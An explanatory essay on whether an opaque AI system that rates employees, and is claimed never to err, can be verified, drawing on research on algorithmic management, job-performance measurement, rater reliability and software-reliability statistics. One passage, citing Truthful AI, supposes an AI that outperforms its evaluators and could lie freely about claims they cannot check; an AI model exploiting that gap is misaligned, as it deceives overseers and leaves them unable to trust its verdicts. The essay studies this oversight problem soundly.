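# Whether people can verify that an AI system judges performance without error when they cannot follow its reasoning

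## The claim of infallibility and what checking it would take

A judge system is an AI system that issues verdicts on how well people do their work. Employers have used software to rate staff for years, and the ratings increasingly affect pay, promotion and dismissal. If judge systems come to reason in ways their overseers cannot follow, the people who rely on them will need another way to check whether the verdicts are right. This is hard even when a system is only supposed to be good at its job, and much harder when someone claims that it never errs.

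Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees. Once a year, an AI system judges each of them from the firm's records (output, messages, customer complaints, colleagues' comments) and returns one of two verdicts: "meets the standard" or "does not". This year 500 people get the second verdict, and the firm dismisses them all. The managers have full access to the system but cannot follow how it got from the records to the verdicts. The vendor has told them that the system makes no mistakes.

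### Software that already rates people

The firm is invented, but real firms already use "algorithmic management", the researchers' term for software that assigns work, rates it and flags who is falling behind. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 survey of managers by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, found such tools in common use in most of the countries it covered. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 90% of the American managers had at least one, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Those figures include tools that only instruct or monitor. The OECD puts adoption of tools that evaluate performance at 35%, ranging from 27% in Italy to 40% in France, and at 11% in Japan. Desmarais (2025), reporting on a study for the European Commission, says a quarter of Europe's workplaces go further and use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers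 traditionally made.

Much of the data used in the ratings records activity. The Observer reported in May 2026 that productivity platforms reduce keystrokes, mouse movements, screen time and messages to a single performance score, which is then used in decisions on pay, promotion and dismissal. In Amazon's warehouses, according to the same article, more than 30 minutes of inactivity triggers an automatic warning, and more than two hours starts a dismissal process without any manager. The article reasonably objects that this measures activity rather than performance, since someone who thinks best away from the keyboard will look idle. It also warns that a model trained on old ratings will reproduce the biases of the people who gave them. The Contrarian reports that Stephen Normandin had delivered parcels for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years when, in 2020, the company began sending him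 to locked apartment complexes before dawn. His scores fell, and Amazon dismissed him in a letter citing them, by this account without any manager's involvement.

Sometimes the people affected do not even know whether software judged them. Meta cut 10% of its workforce in May 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems*), and twenty-six workers then sued. They allege that the company relied on AI systems and keystroke monitoring to choose whom to lay off, and that it disproportionately chose people with disabilities or on medical or parental leave (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Meta replies that people made the decisions. The judge declined to halt the layoffs, without ruling on the merits, and said that he might reconsider given more evidence on "whether and how AI was used" (Outlook Business,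 *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims*). He did order Meta to justify its choice of four workers whose visas depended on their jobs (Outlook Business, *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*).

None of this yields an error rate. The managers in the OECD survey often felt that the tools improved their decisions, but they also said that they could not easily follow the tools' logic and that it was unclear who answers for the results. Nobody seems to have measured whether their decisions actually improved. For most current systems, it is probably fair to say that people have trouble following them and that no one has shown they judge better than a competent manager.

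### Infallible, reliable, calibrated

An infallible system is never wrong, whatever case it is given. This is a stronger claim than saying it has made no errors so far. A system that has judged without error for ten years may not yet have been given a case it would get wrong.

A reliable system is wrong at a rate below a stated bound, for a stated kind of case. The kind of case matters as much as the bound, because the same overall accuracy can have very different consequences. Suppose 99% of the firm's 10,000 verdicts are right and 100 are wrong. If all 100 errors concern people who passed, the firm has kept 100 employees who fall short of its standard but has dismissed nobody by mistake. If all 100 are among the 500 dismissals, one dismissal in five is wrong.

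A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 900 will be right and about 100 wrong, so calibration is far from infallibility. A calibrated system can even be useless. If 95% of staff meet the standard, a program that passes everybody with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish good employees from bad ones.

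An opaque system reaches its verdicts by steps that the people relying on them cannot follow, even with full access to the system. People cannot tell from opacity alone whether a system makes errors. A rule that dismisses people after two idle hours is easy to follow but may still pick out the wrong people. In principle, a system could also be right every time through steps that nobody can follow.

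### Why a person might not be able to follow

People use "black box" for several different problems. One is secrecy, when the vendor will not show the model or the employer will not show the score. A court order or a contract clause can fix that. Another is lack of training. A personnel director may not understand the linear algebra in the files, but the firm can hire a statistician who does. The problem that matters for the firm is reasoning too complex for any person to follow, even if the vendor discloses everything and the best experts study it.

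Paul Humphreys brought the idea into philosophy in 2004 under the name "epistemic opacity". He was writing about computer simulations, and said that most of their steps are not "open to direct inspection and verification". There are more relevant steps than a human can follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which quotes him, notes that opacity from complexity affects all users equally, unlike opacity from secrecy or lack of training.

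Humphreys later defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, meaning roughly everything that bears on whether to believe the result. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that on this definition a system is opaque only to somebody, not in itself. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, "essential" opacity, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), in which the person cannot know all those elements because of the kind of knower they are. A firm that merely lacks the knowledge may be able to hire a statistician, but that would not remove essential opacity. *Grounds for trust* (2019) reads the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, and asks whether a person has access to them and can survey them. That version suits a judge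 system well, since a dismissed employee would ask for a justification. Disclosure gives her access to it but does not ensure that anyone can survey all of it.

Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, are the standard example of epistemic opacity. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that every weight in a network, "billions as there may be", can be inspected, yet the network is still epistemically opaque. The weights are numbers, and none is labelled with a reason such as "missed two deadlines". Even the designers, who have full access to the learning process, might not understand how the network learns, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026).

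Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions of very advanced systems nothing will ever close this gap. His example is a lending system that looks at a hundred facts about an applicant. Listing all hundred with the network's weights would be exact but useless as an explanation, while naming only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and could have changed the result. His general argument seems weaker. He treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression and reasons that, because some strings have no shorter exact version, some decisions have no short exact explanation. This does not show that any particular dismissal is one of them, and an employer might settle for an explanation that is less than 100% exact. Still, if the firm gets a two-line reason with each of its 500 dismissals,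 each reason is only a summary, and a summary can look sensible when the verdict behind it is wrong.

### One error refutes it, no record proves it

An infallible system would give the correct verdict in every case anyone could put to it. One wrong verdict is enough to refute a claim of infallibility, but proving the claim by trial would require testing every possible case.

Even if the firm's records reduced each employee to only 20 facts with ten possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ possible employees. At 10,000 verdicts a year, the firm would need 10¹⁶ years to try each of them once. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that the number of test cases needed for a fixed level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways in which cases can vary, so nobody can test every combination or know beforehand whether an untested one will go wrong. Success on similar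 cases also helps less than one would like, since a system may fail on a case that seems easier than those it has passed. Burden asks how to judge a chess program that could beat a world champion and lose to an amateur.

He also argues that evaluation is really prediction, and this seems right for the firm. Last year's 10,000 verdicts matter now for what they suggest about next year's, when there will be new people, new jobs and perhaps a new version of the system. (How strongly a clean record supports such a prediction is a question for statistics.)

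Refuting the claim is harder than it looks, because an error refutes it only once somebody has confirmed the error, which requires T(*c*), the correct answer. Arithmetic has a correct answer, but two competent managers may disagree about whether the same person "meets the standard". A vendor determined to keep the word "infallible" can always reply that the managers were wrong. If the vendor does so every time, the claim can't be refuted, but it also doesn't mean much anymore.

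Proof can in principle show that a system makes no errors. Mathematicians prove things about infinitely many cases without checking each one, and a patient person could check a noughts-and-crosses program completely. But a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as correct and a system that somebody can reason about, and the firm has neither.

### What an employer might settle for

A firm can have a good reason to use a judge system even if it is not infallible. The firm might accept a limited error rate, say at most one wrong dismissal in a hundred, which here means up to five people a year. Or it might require only that the system make fewer errors than its managers did, which could be a low bar. According to research by Alan Colquitt cited in the Observer, performance ratings reveal nearly as much about the rater as about the person rated.

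Still, the firm cannot tell whether the system meets the standard unless it knows how often the managers were wrong. Comparing the system's verdicts with the managers' measures only how often they agree. Suppose the managers are wrong in 1,000 of their 10,000 verdicts. An infallible system would disagree with them about those 1,000 and score 90%. A system that repeated all the managers' mistakes and added 1,000 of its own would also score 90%.

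A system that makes fewer errors overall may still make more errors about some groups. For example, it could make half as many mistakes as the managers and make most of them about people on medical leave.

### Penalise or accept

Even these modest claims require somebody to check verdicts, and whoever does this faces a dilemma. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes it for AI systems that make statements. Suppose a system understands a topic better than its evaluators do and makes a claim they cannot verify. If they penalise the system, users lose the benefit of its better understanding. If they assume the claim is correct, the system can lie freely.

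If a panel of senior managers took the evaluators' place, it might find ample reason in the files for the verdicts on many of the 500, but for one woman find only good output, contented customers and no complaints. The panel could not tell whether the system had detected something beyond its own understanding or had made a mistake. If the panel overrules every verdict it cannot confirm, the firm ends up with the panel's judgement at a higher price. If it lets those verdicts stand, it accepts the wrong ones along with the right ones and never tests the claim of infallibility. The possible harms are also unequal, since overruling a verdict may leave the firm with an employee it would rather not have, while accepting one may take a good employee's job. For a surgeon's licence, one might weigh these harms the other way.

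Evans and colleagues suggest a partial solution for questions that evaluators cannot settle, which is to allow the system to make statements about them as long as it does so without confidence. A reader can treat such a statement with caution, but this helps much less here because the firm cannot dismiss someone tentatively.

In 2021 Evans and colleagues did not think the problem of checking an AI that outperforms people had arrived, because a group of human experts, given enough time, could still do better than AI on almost all questions. They expected it to arrive topic by topic, before AI overtook people at everything. In performance appraisal, the public evidence suggests it may not have arrived yet. Reviewers struggle to follow the scores, but nobody has shown that the scores reflect an insight the reviewers lack, so overruling them probably does little harm. It would do more harm if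 the system judged better than its reviewers. The simplest hope is that a system trained to be right where people can check will also be right where they cannot, but Evans and colleagues call it very unclear whether that would hold.

Otherwise the firm has to check something other than the steps of the reasoning, or get help with them. There are several candidates:

- It can keep a track record, counting how often past verdicts proved right in the cases where someone found out.
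- It can go looking for wrong verdicts that would otherwise stay hidden, since people who have left rarely get a chance to prove the firm wrong.
- It can put related cases to the system and see whether the verdicts fit together, without knowing which of them are correct.
- It can demand an argument that a person is able to check without having been able to find it, in the way that a chess player can check a forced mate (a second AI system might help by attacking the argument).
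- It can read the text that a language model writes while working towards a verdict, or inspect the mechanisms inside the model, which Evans and colleagues compare to verifying the axioms of a formal system instead of its theorems.
- It can let outsiders audit the system against stated criteria, perhaps as a condition for a licence.
- It can give a human reviewer the power to overturn a verdict, and the employee a right to appeal.

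## What makes a verdict on someone's performance correct

Before the firm can count how many of its 10,000 verdicts were right, it has to know what makes a verdict right. Industrial psychologists, who study people at work, call this the "criterion problem". A criterion is a measure of job performance used to evaluate something else, such as a hiring test. The test is good if the people who pass it go on to do good work, so somebody first has to say who is doing good work. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews attempts to do this going back to 1917.

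Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, explains that the problem has lasted because employers can check a hiring test against a measure of job performance, but generally have nothing further against which to check that measure. She suggests that anyone who doubts this ask a group of workers in the same job how to measure their performance, and see how hard it is for them to agree.

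### Several components and no natural weights

Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, say that no indicator captures everything a person contributes to an organisation's goals, though psychologists once hoped to get close to such an "ultimate" criterion. They define performance as the things people do that contribute to those goals, and sort these into eight components: technical performance (which includes dealing with customers), communication, initiative and effort, counterproductive behaviour (such as theft or bullying), leading subordinates, managing resources, leadership among colleagues, and management among colleagues.

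Scores on the components tend to rise and fall together, but Campbell and Wiernik deny that they all reflect one underlying quality. In their view, the overall score an employer needs for a decision such as promotion does not exist until somebody weights the components and combines them.

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a case with explicit weights. Researchers scored Marine Corps riflemen on practical tests. Core infantry duties counted for 60% of the total, live fire with a rifle for 25%, and harder versions of two core tasks for 15%. Suppose one rifleman scores 80, 50 and 60 on these, and another scores 65, 90 and 60. With the Marine weights, the second man wins by 70.5 to 69.5. If core duties counted for 70% and live fire for 15%, the first would win by 72.5 to 68. A commander could defend either set of weights by pointing to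 what he needs riflemen for, but testing the two men further would not show which set is right.

Psychologists disagree about what counts as performance. Campbell and Wiernik leave out results such as sales unless the person controls them, whereas Viswesvaran and Ones (2005), in *Job Performance*, include outcomes as well as actions and behaviours. A salesman who does everything well in a collapsing market could therefore pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

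### What evidence can settle

Suppose the judge system returns "does not meet the standard" for a woman who missed six of her forty deadlines, made two pricing errors and trained three new colleagues. Anyone with the records can check the deadlines and the errors, and with more work could find out whether another department's late deliveries caused the six misses. If the verdict depends on her having missed a seventh deadline, and she in fact met it, the system has made a mistake whatever anyone thinks of the standard.

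No record shows whether an employee who trained three colleagues has made up for missing six deadlines, or whether six is too many. Two AI systems judging her could get every fact right and still reach opposite verdicts. The records also depend on choices, because somebody had to decide what counts as a pricing error and whom to blame when a team misses a deadline.

Evidence can help set the weights. If the firm wants to keep its customers, it can study whether they leave because of late deliveries or rude replies, and weight punctuality and courtesy accordingly. Gottfredson treats the link between a measure and the organisation's goals as a testable hypothesis. But evidence cannot settle how much the firm should care about keeping customers compared with, for example, developing its junior staff. She concludes that choosing a measure is ultimately a judgement about how highly the organisation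 values different kinds of performance.

The claim that the system is infallible is ambiguous. It could mean that the system never gets a fact wrong, which somebody could in principle check. Or it could mean that the system also gives each criterion the right weight and uses the right cut-off, and it isn't clear that a right weight or cut-off exists until the firm chooses one.

### How far supervisors agree

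In practice, most firms let a supervisor decide. This might be good enough if supervisors mostly agreed, since their shared opinion would at least give the AI system a stable target.

Researchers measure the agreement by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same people. The result, called interrater reliability, is 1 if the two sets of ratings match perfectly apart from differences of scale, and 0 if knowing one supervisor's rating doesn't help predict the other's. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, estimated it at 0.52 for overall job performance. Shen and colleagues (2014), who defend this estimate against critics who think it is too low, note that it draws on 40 studies and 14,650 people.

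Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024) got a higher figure, 0.65, in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, which combined 132 samples using a method that stops the largest studies from dominating the average. They also found less agreement about managers (0.57) than about everyone else (0.68), and they advise against using one overall average. The firm should therefore expect its supervisors to agree less about its managers, whose work is presumably harder to observe. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.22 between people's ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them.

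Much of the disagreement seems to come from raters' own tendencies, such as being generous or harsh. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed two data sets, each covering more than 2,000 managers who had been rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Raters' tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other, while the performance of the person rated accounted for 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

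Disagreement between raters may partly reflect real differences in performance, so it does not show that ratings are mostly prejudice. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues point out that the 0.52 figure rests on the assumption that every difference between raters is bias. They cite Murphy and DeShon, who objected in 2000 that two supervisors may see different sides of the same person. One may watch her with clients and the other watch her run the logistics, and she may really be better at one than the other. Jackson and colleagues attribute more than 49% of the variation in their own data to raters, much as Scullen and colleagues did, but they show that reliability rises considerably if even a moderate part of this variation reflects real differences in performance.

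Some evidence supports the objection. Jackson and colleagues report provisional estimates of around 0.8 from occupations such as healthcare, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time. So some of the disagreement elsewhere probably arises because raters watch different things. Some of it is surely error too, since even highly trained raters make known mistakes in standardised exercises.

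### Why a perfect judge would look wrong

Even an infallible system would disagree with supervisors whenever they are wrong. The reliability of their ratings limits how closely the system can match them.

Write a supervisor's rating of a person as X = T + E, where T is the person's true performance and E is the supervisor's error, and assume for now that the error is unrelated to true performance. Reliability, in the classical definition that Gottfredson gives, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true differences between people:

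r = Var(T) / Var(X)

A perfect judge returns T for everybody. Its correlation with the ratings is the covariance of T and X divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because E is unrelated to T, that covariance is just Var(T), which leaves:

corr(T, X) = Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √r

If a supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with them at 0.72 at most. The newer reliability estimate of 0.65 raises that maximum to 0.81. If Murphy and DeShon are right that some of the disagreement between raters is real rather than error, the maximum is higher. A reliability of 0.8, for example, would put it at 0.89.

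Even with a correlation of 0.72, the perfect judge and a supervisor would often disagree about whom to dismiss. Suppose each scores all 10,000 employees and lists the weakest 500. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, only about 200 names will be on both lists. (Two supervisors whose ratings correlate at 0.52 would share about 130.) If the firm treated the supervisor's list as correct, it would conclude that the perfect judge had got about 300 of its 500 dismissals wrong.

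A system can exceed the ceiling only by predicting the supervisors' errors as well as people's performance. A system trained on the ratings can learn to do this because much of the error is habit, such as marking down quiet people. In the first data set from Scullen and colleagues, a judge that knew only everybody's true performance would correlate with the ratings at √0.21, or 0.46. A judge that also knew every rater's habits would reach √0.83, or 0.91. (The 0.46 is lower than the 0.72 ceiling partly because they studied managers, and mixed bosses' ratings with those of peers, subordinates and the managers themselves.) So if a vendor reports a correlation of 0.9 with the ratings of individual supervisors, the firm should suspect that the system has learned the supervisors' habits. A correlation of 0.6 is harder to interpret, because a system could reach it either by judging performance fairly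 or by imitating the supervisors well.

The firm can raise the ceiling by averaging several supervisors' ratings. If each rating has a reliability of 0.52 and the errors are independent, averaging two ratings raises the reliability to 0.68 and the ceiling to 0.83, and averaging ten raises them to 0.92 and 0.96. Few employees have ten supervisors who know their work, though. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between supervisors. If they all underrate people who work from home, the average will too, and the formula will count the shared bias as true performance. A perfect judge would not share the bias, so its agreement with the ratings would fall below even the calculated ceiling.

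### Other standards the firm could use

Supervisors' ratings have problems besides unreliability. Campbell and Wiernik report that when pay or jobs depend on the rating, raters have often cared less about accuracy than about rewarding or punishing someone, doing what the organisation expects or protecting their own interests. Campbell and Wiernik still think that ratings capture performance fairly well, and better when raters have training, time and a clear description of what they are rating, but they doubt that many firms provide these conditions.

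A firm that distrusts ratings can look for a more objective measure. Psychologists check such measures for two faults. A measure is "contaminated" if it reflects things other than doing the job well, and "deficient" if it leaves out part of doing the job well. The National Research Council finds both faults in the grades soldiers get during training, which may depend more on verbal ability than the job does and may leave out handling the equipment. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a text from the American society of industrial psychologists, gives an example of contamination in which a supervisor learns that someone came top in a reasoning test and then rates her decisions more highly. A judge system that reads old test scores in the personnel files could do the same.

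Sales and output suffer from both faults. A salesman with a rich territory will outsell a better salesman with a poor one. Campbell and Wiernik mention research finding that mutual fund managers' results in one year do not predict their results in the next, so a firm that fired its worst performers each year would be firing people for bad luck. Sales are a better measure when chance evens out the conditions, as when a call centre randomly assigns telephone numbers to staff who ask for donations. Campbell and Wiernik reject rating teachers by their pupils' test-score gains partly because schools do not assign pupils at random. Even with random assignment, sales leave out most of what someone does for colleagues.

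Colleagues can see some of this. Lance et al. (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, argue that supervisors, peers and subordinates have different and perhaps equally valid views of the same person. But Viswesvaran et al. found that peers seem to agree with one another even less than supervisors do. Dierdorff and Surface (2007), in *Placing Peer Ratings in Context*, followed the peer ratings of 740 people through three situations and found that the situation systematically affected the ratings, in addition to how well people performed.

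Later promotion is an unreliable test of a verdict, even though it comes afterward and other people may have made the decision. Campbell and Wiernik warn against confusing promotion with performance. Someone may miss a promotion because no post fell vacant, or get one because the director likes her. The test is also circular if managers see the system's verdicts, because they will tend to promote the people it praised, and those promotions will seem to confirm the praise. And the firm never finds out how the 500 people it dismissed would have done.

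Or the firm could set everyone a practical test. Each person would get the same task, but a test usually covers only one or a few parts of the job. People also try harder when they know someone is watching. Campbell and Wiernik cite an estimated correlation of 0.42 between people's best performance and their typical performance. This is only a small problem for a test of emergency landings, because a pilot will try hard in a real emergency too. For most of the firm's jobs, typical performance matters more.

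### Language models as appraisers

Several recent studies have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as judges of people's work. Most treat human ratings as the correct answer, so the ceiling applies to these studies too.

An early paper, *From Text to Insight* (2024), found that GPT-4's ratings of written work were comparable to human ratings and more consistent. Consistency is an advantage over a tired manager, but consistent ratings can still be wrong, for example if a program gives everyone three out of five.

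Newer models have done well on skills closer to what the firm wants to judge. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters of clinical communication, treating the raters' consensus as the correct answer. The model correlated with that consensus at 0.759 and ranked third among six sources of ratings, comfortably within the human range. However, the researchers had chosen this model from several partly because it agreed with human ratings. And if the human raters shared a mistaken idea of good communication, a perfect judge might have ranked below all of them.

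*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports a similar test on conflict resolution and project management. Two human experts agreed only moderately, even after several rounds of training together, with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the researchers concluded that it could replace them for rating on a larger scale. That conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to get similar ratings more cheaply, but the test doesn't establish who was right when the experts disagreed.

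Some researchers explicitly ask a model to predict a rater's judgment. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting how a manager would view a colleague's response to a task. The prompt starts with earlier responses and the ratings managers gave them, so that the model can calibrate. This is a sensible way to forecast a manager's opinion, but a judge of performance built this way would learn the manager's habits along with the manager's insight.

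An AI system can match human raters and still fall far short of a perfect judge. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that human reviewers' scores for scientific papers correlated with one another at only 0.264, and that one model scored slightly higher, at 0.281. If 0.264 is the reliability of a single reviewer, a perfect reviewer could reach about 0.51 on the same test.

A model may also match the ratings without evaluating anything. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, had three models score 58 journal articles from one university department. The scores correlated moderately with the department's own quality ratings, whether the models had the full text or only the title and abstract. Since nobody can properly evaluate an article from its abstract, the researchers call the result a guess rather than an evaluation.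 The models were already old when the study appeared, and a newer one might make more use of the full text. A firm could run a similar test on its judge system. If the system gives much the same scores from job titles and departments alone, then its agreement with supervisors has little to do with how anyone worked.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) comes closest to separating judging from imitating. When there was no clear objective standard and the models rated people one at a time, they bunched their ratings near the middle of the scale and were too lenient, as human raters often are. When they rated several people together, their ratings were more spread out and more accurate. When the models had objective but noisy signals of performance, they were substantially more accurate than human raters. This fits the division between fact and standard. A model may well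 be better than a manager at working out from patchy records how much somebody produced, but that doesn't settle how much output is enough.

### A standard the firm lays down

The firm could reply that because it pays the wages, it can decide what counts as good work and write it down. Campbell and Wiernik would largely agree, provided that whoever has the authority to make that decision under the organisation's charter backs it.

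Suppose the firm decides that an employee meets the standard if she meets at least 85% of her deadlines, makes no more than three pricing errors a year, and averages at least three out of five for teamwork from two trained reviewers. The woman who missed six deadlines out of forty met exactly 85% of them, and she made only two pricing errors. If her reviewers gave her a four and a three for teamwork, then "does not meet the standard" is the wrong verdict, and people can see this without following the system's reasoning.

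When the firm defines teamwork as the average of two reviewers' scores, it makes their biases part of the definition. If both reviewers dislike quiet people, a system that predicts a low score for a quiet man counts as correct, while a perfect judge of teamwork who sees that he is an excellent colleague counts as wrong. The firm could add more reviewers or train them better, but it would eventually have to treat their opinion as the correct answer.

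The firm could remove opinion from its standard by keeping only the parts that anyone can count. Every verdict would then have a correct answer, but a short program could work it out, so the firm would have no use for an AI judge whose reasoning it cannot follow. It presumably wanted such a judge to account for what the counts miss, such as a colleague whom everybody asks for help. If the firm adds "contributes to the team" to the standard and leaves the judge to interpret the phrase, verdicts can reflect that kind of help, but the firm can no longer check whether they are correct.

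When a standard is exact enough to check, the check shows whether the verdicts conform to it. An examiner could confirm that all 500 dismissals followed the written standard without learning whether 85% was a sensible figure, or whether the firm should have counted the three colleagues the employee trained. The employee could accept every fact in her file and still object to the standard itself. She would then be disagreeing with the people who wrote it, and the fact that the judge system applied it without error would not be evidence for either side.

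## How much a track record can show

Suppose the firm has written down its standard, and a panel can always establish whether a past verdict was right. The firm can then check old verdicts and count the errors without anyone following the system's reasoning. At best, it will find no errors.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the system's error rate, the chance that it gets a randomly chosen case wrong. If the firm checks n verdicts picked at random, and an error in one does not make an error in another more likely, the chance of finding no errors is

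(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that errs on average once in 100 verdicts has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 verdicts without an error. For a system that errs once in 1,000, the chance is 37%. So 1,000 correct verdicts in a row practically rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 1,000.

By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the error rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

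(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the panel checks 1,000 verdicts and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. Among 10,000 staff, there could still be up to 30 wrong verdicts a year, though there may be far fewer or none.

All 30 errors could be wrongful dismissals. The system dismisses 500 of the 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 verdicts contains only about 50 dismissals, and 50 dismissals without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as about 6%. A firm that worries mainly about wrongful dismissals should therefore sample from the dismissals alone. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 100 is wrong, it needs to check 299 and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check 473 in total and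 find no others.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the error rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

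### A test for a nuclear reactor

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a stricter test of the same kind for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings require it. One of them had taken part in discussions about the software. The utility company wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands, meaning times when it had to shut down the reactor. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the exact requirement is 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. The target was modest because the reactor had other protections, including a simple backup system without software.

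If the firm's panel checked 4,603 verdicts and found no errors, the firm could say with 99% confidence that the system makes at most 10 wrong verdicts a year. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating this as near certainty that the error rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The remaining 1% covers every worse error rate, including very bad ones, and the test does not show which to expect.

Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen after a failure. A regulator would insist that the developers fix the fault, and might then ask the new version to pass the same test again. This is less strict than it seems. It gives no credit for the successes before the failure, but a system allowed unlimited retakes will eventually pass by luck, whatever its failure rate. Littlewood and Wright propose to count the earlier failure against the new version. If the software fails on the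 first demand, the new version must complete 6,634 demands without failure. If it fails on the 1,000th, the requirement is 5,635, and if it fails on the last demand of the original test, the requirement is only 2,033.

An employer should also ask a vendor whether it patches the system after each error and restarts the count. If it does, "4,603 verdicts without an error" is much weaker evidence than it appears.

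### How sure anyone can be of infallibility

The bound 3/n shrinks as the record grows but never reaches zero, so to assess infallibility one has to ask how likely the system is to be perfect. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) distinguishes this probability of perfection from a program's failure rate and shows why someone might prefer it. Suppose a million cars each make 300 trips a year for ten years, and a critical system in the car fails on average once in a billion trips. The chance that no car has a failure in that time is only 5%. If instead one could be 90% sure that the system had no faults, the chance of no failure would be at least 90%, however many trips people made.

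Bayes' theorem shows how a clean record changes the probability of perfection. A perfect system is certain to produce a clean record, so

new belief = b / (b + (1 − b) × q)

where b is the belief in perfection before the test and q is the chance that an imperfect system would have produced the same clean record.

Suppose two managers are each 10% sure that the system is perfect, and then see it give 1,000 correct verdicts in a row. The first thinks that an imperfect system's error rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaged over those rates, the chance of 1,000 correct verdicts is 1 in 1,001, so her belief that the system is perfect rises to about 99%. The second thinks that an imperfect system would err once in 10,000 cases. Such a system has a 90% chance of getting 1,000 verdicts right, so his belief rises to only about 11%.

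They saw the same record, so the difference comes entirely from what they assumed beforehand. The man's assumption seems more realistic. The woman assumed that an imperfect system was as likely as not to be wrong more than half the time, and a vendor could hardly sell a system like that. Her confidence came mostly from learning that the system wasn't terrible. The man would need about 68,000 correct verdicts in a row to become 99% sure, which is nearly seven years of the firm's verdicts with the panel checking every one. A third manager who thought an imperfect system would err once in ten million cases would still be only about 10% sure after that many.

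The starting belief of 10% also needs a justification. Bertolino and Strigini think that confidence in perfection above 90% can be plausible for a program that does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, if it has few lines of code and people have checked it thoroughly. It can also be plausible if the claim covers only particular kinds of failure and somebody has proved that the program is free of them. For any other program, one would want to know how many similar programs from the same company had turned out to have no defects. A judge system that interprets messages and complaints is far more complex than a threshold comparison, and nobody has a list of earlier judge systems that proved perfect, so even 10% seems too high.

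Testing is still worthwhile for someone who believes a system is perfect, because the belief may be badly wrong. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which its makers delivered with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have revealed the defect.

### Why testing cannot reach very low error rates

Engineers faced this problem long before AI systems judged employees, because civil aviation required that some equipment suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that nobody could show, with the methods then available, that software met such a requirement.

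They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts with no particular belief about a system's reliability, then after any period without failure, the chance of an equally long one to follow is only 50%. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A more confident observer needs less time, but only because of confidence they had before the test. For example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before starting.

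If the judge system makes no errors for ten years, this formula gives it a 10/11, or 91%, chance of making none in the next year. Even with such a strong record, the firm should expect about a one in eleven chance of at least one wrong verdict that year.

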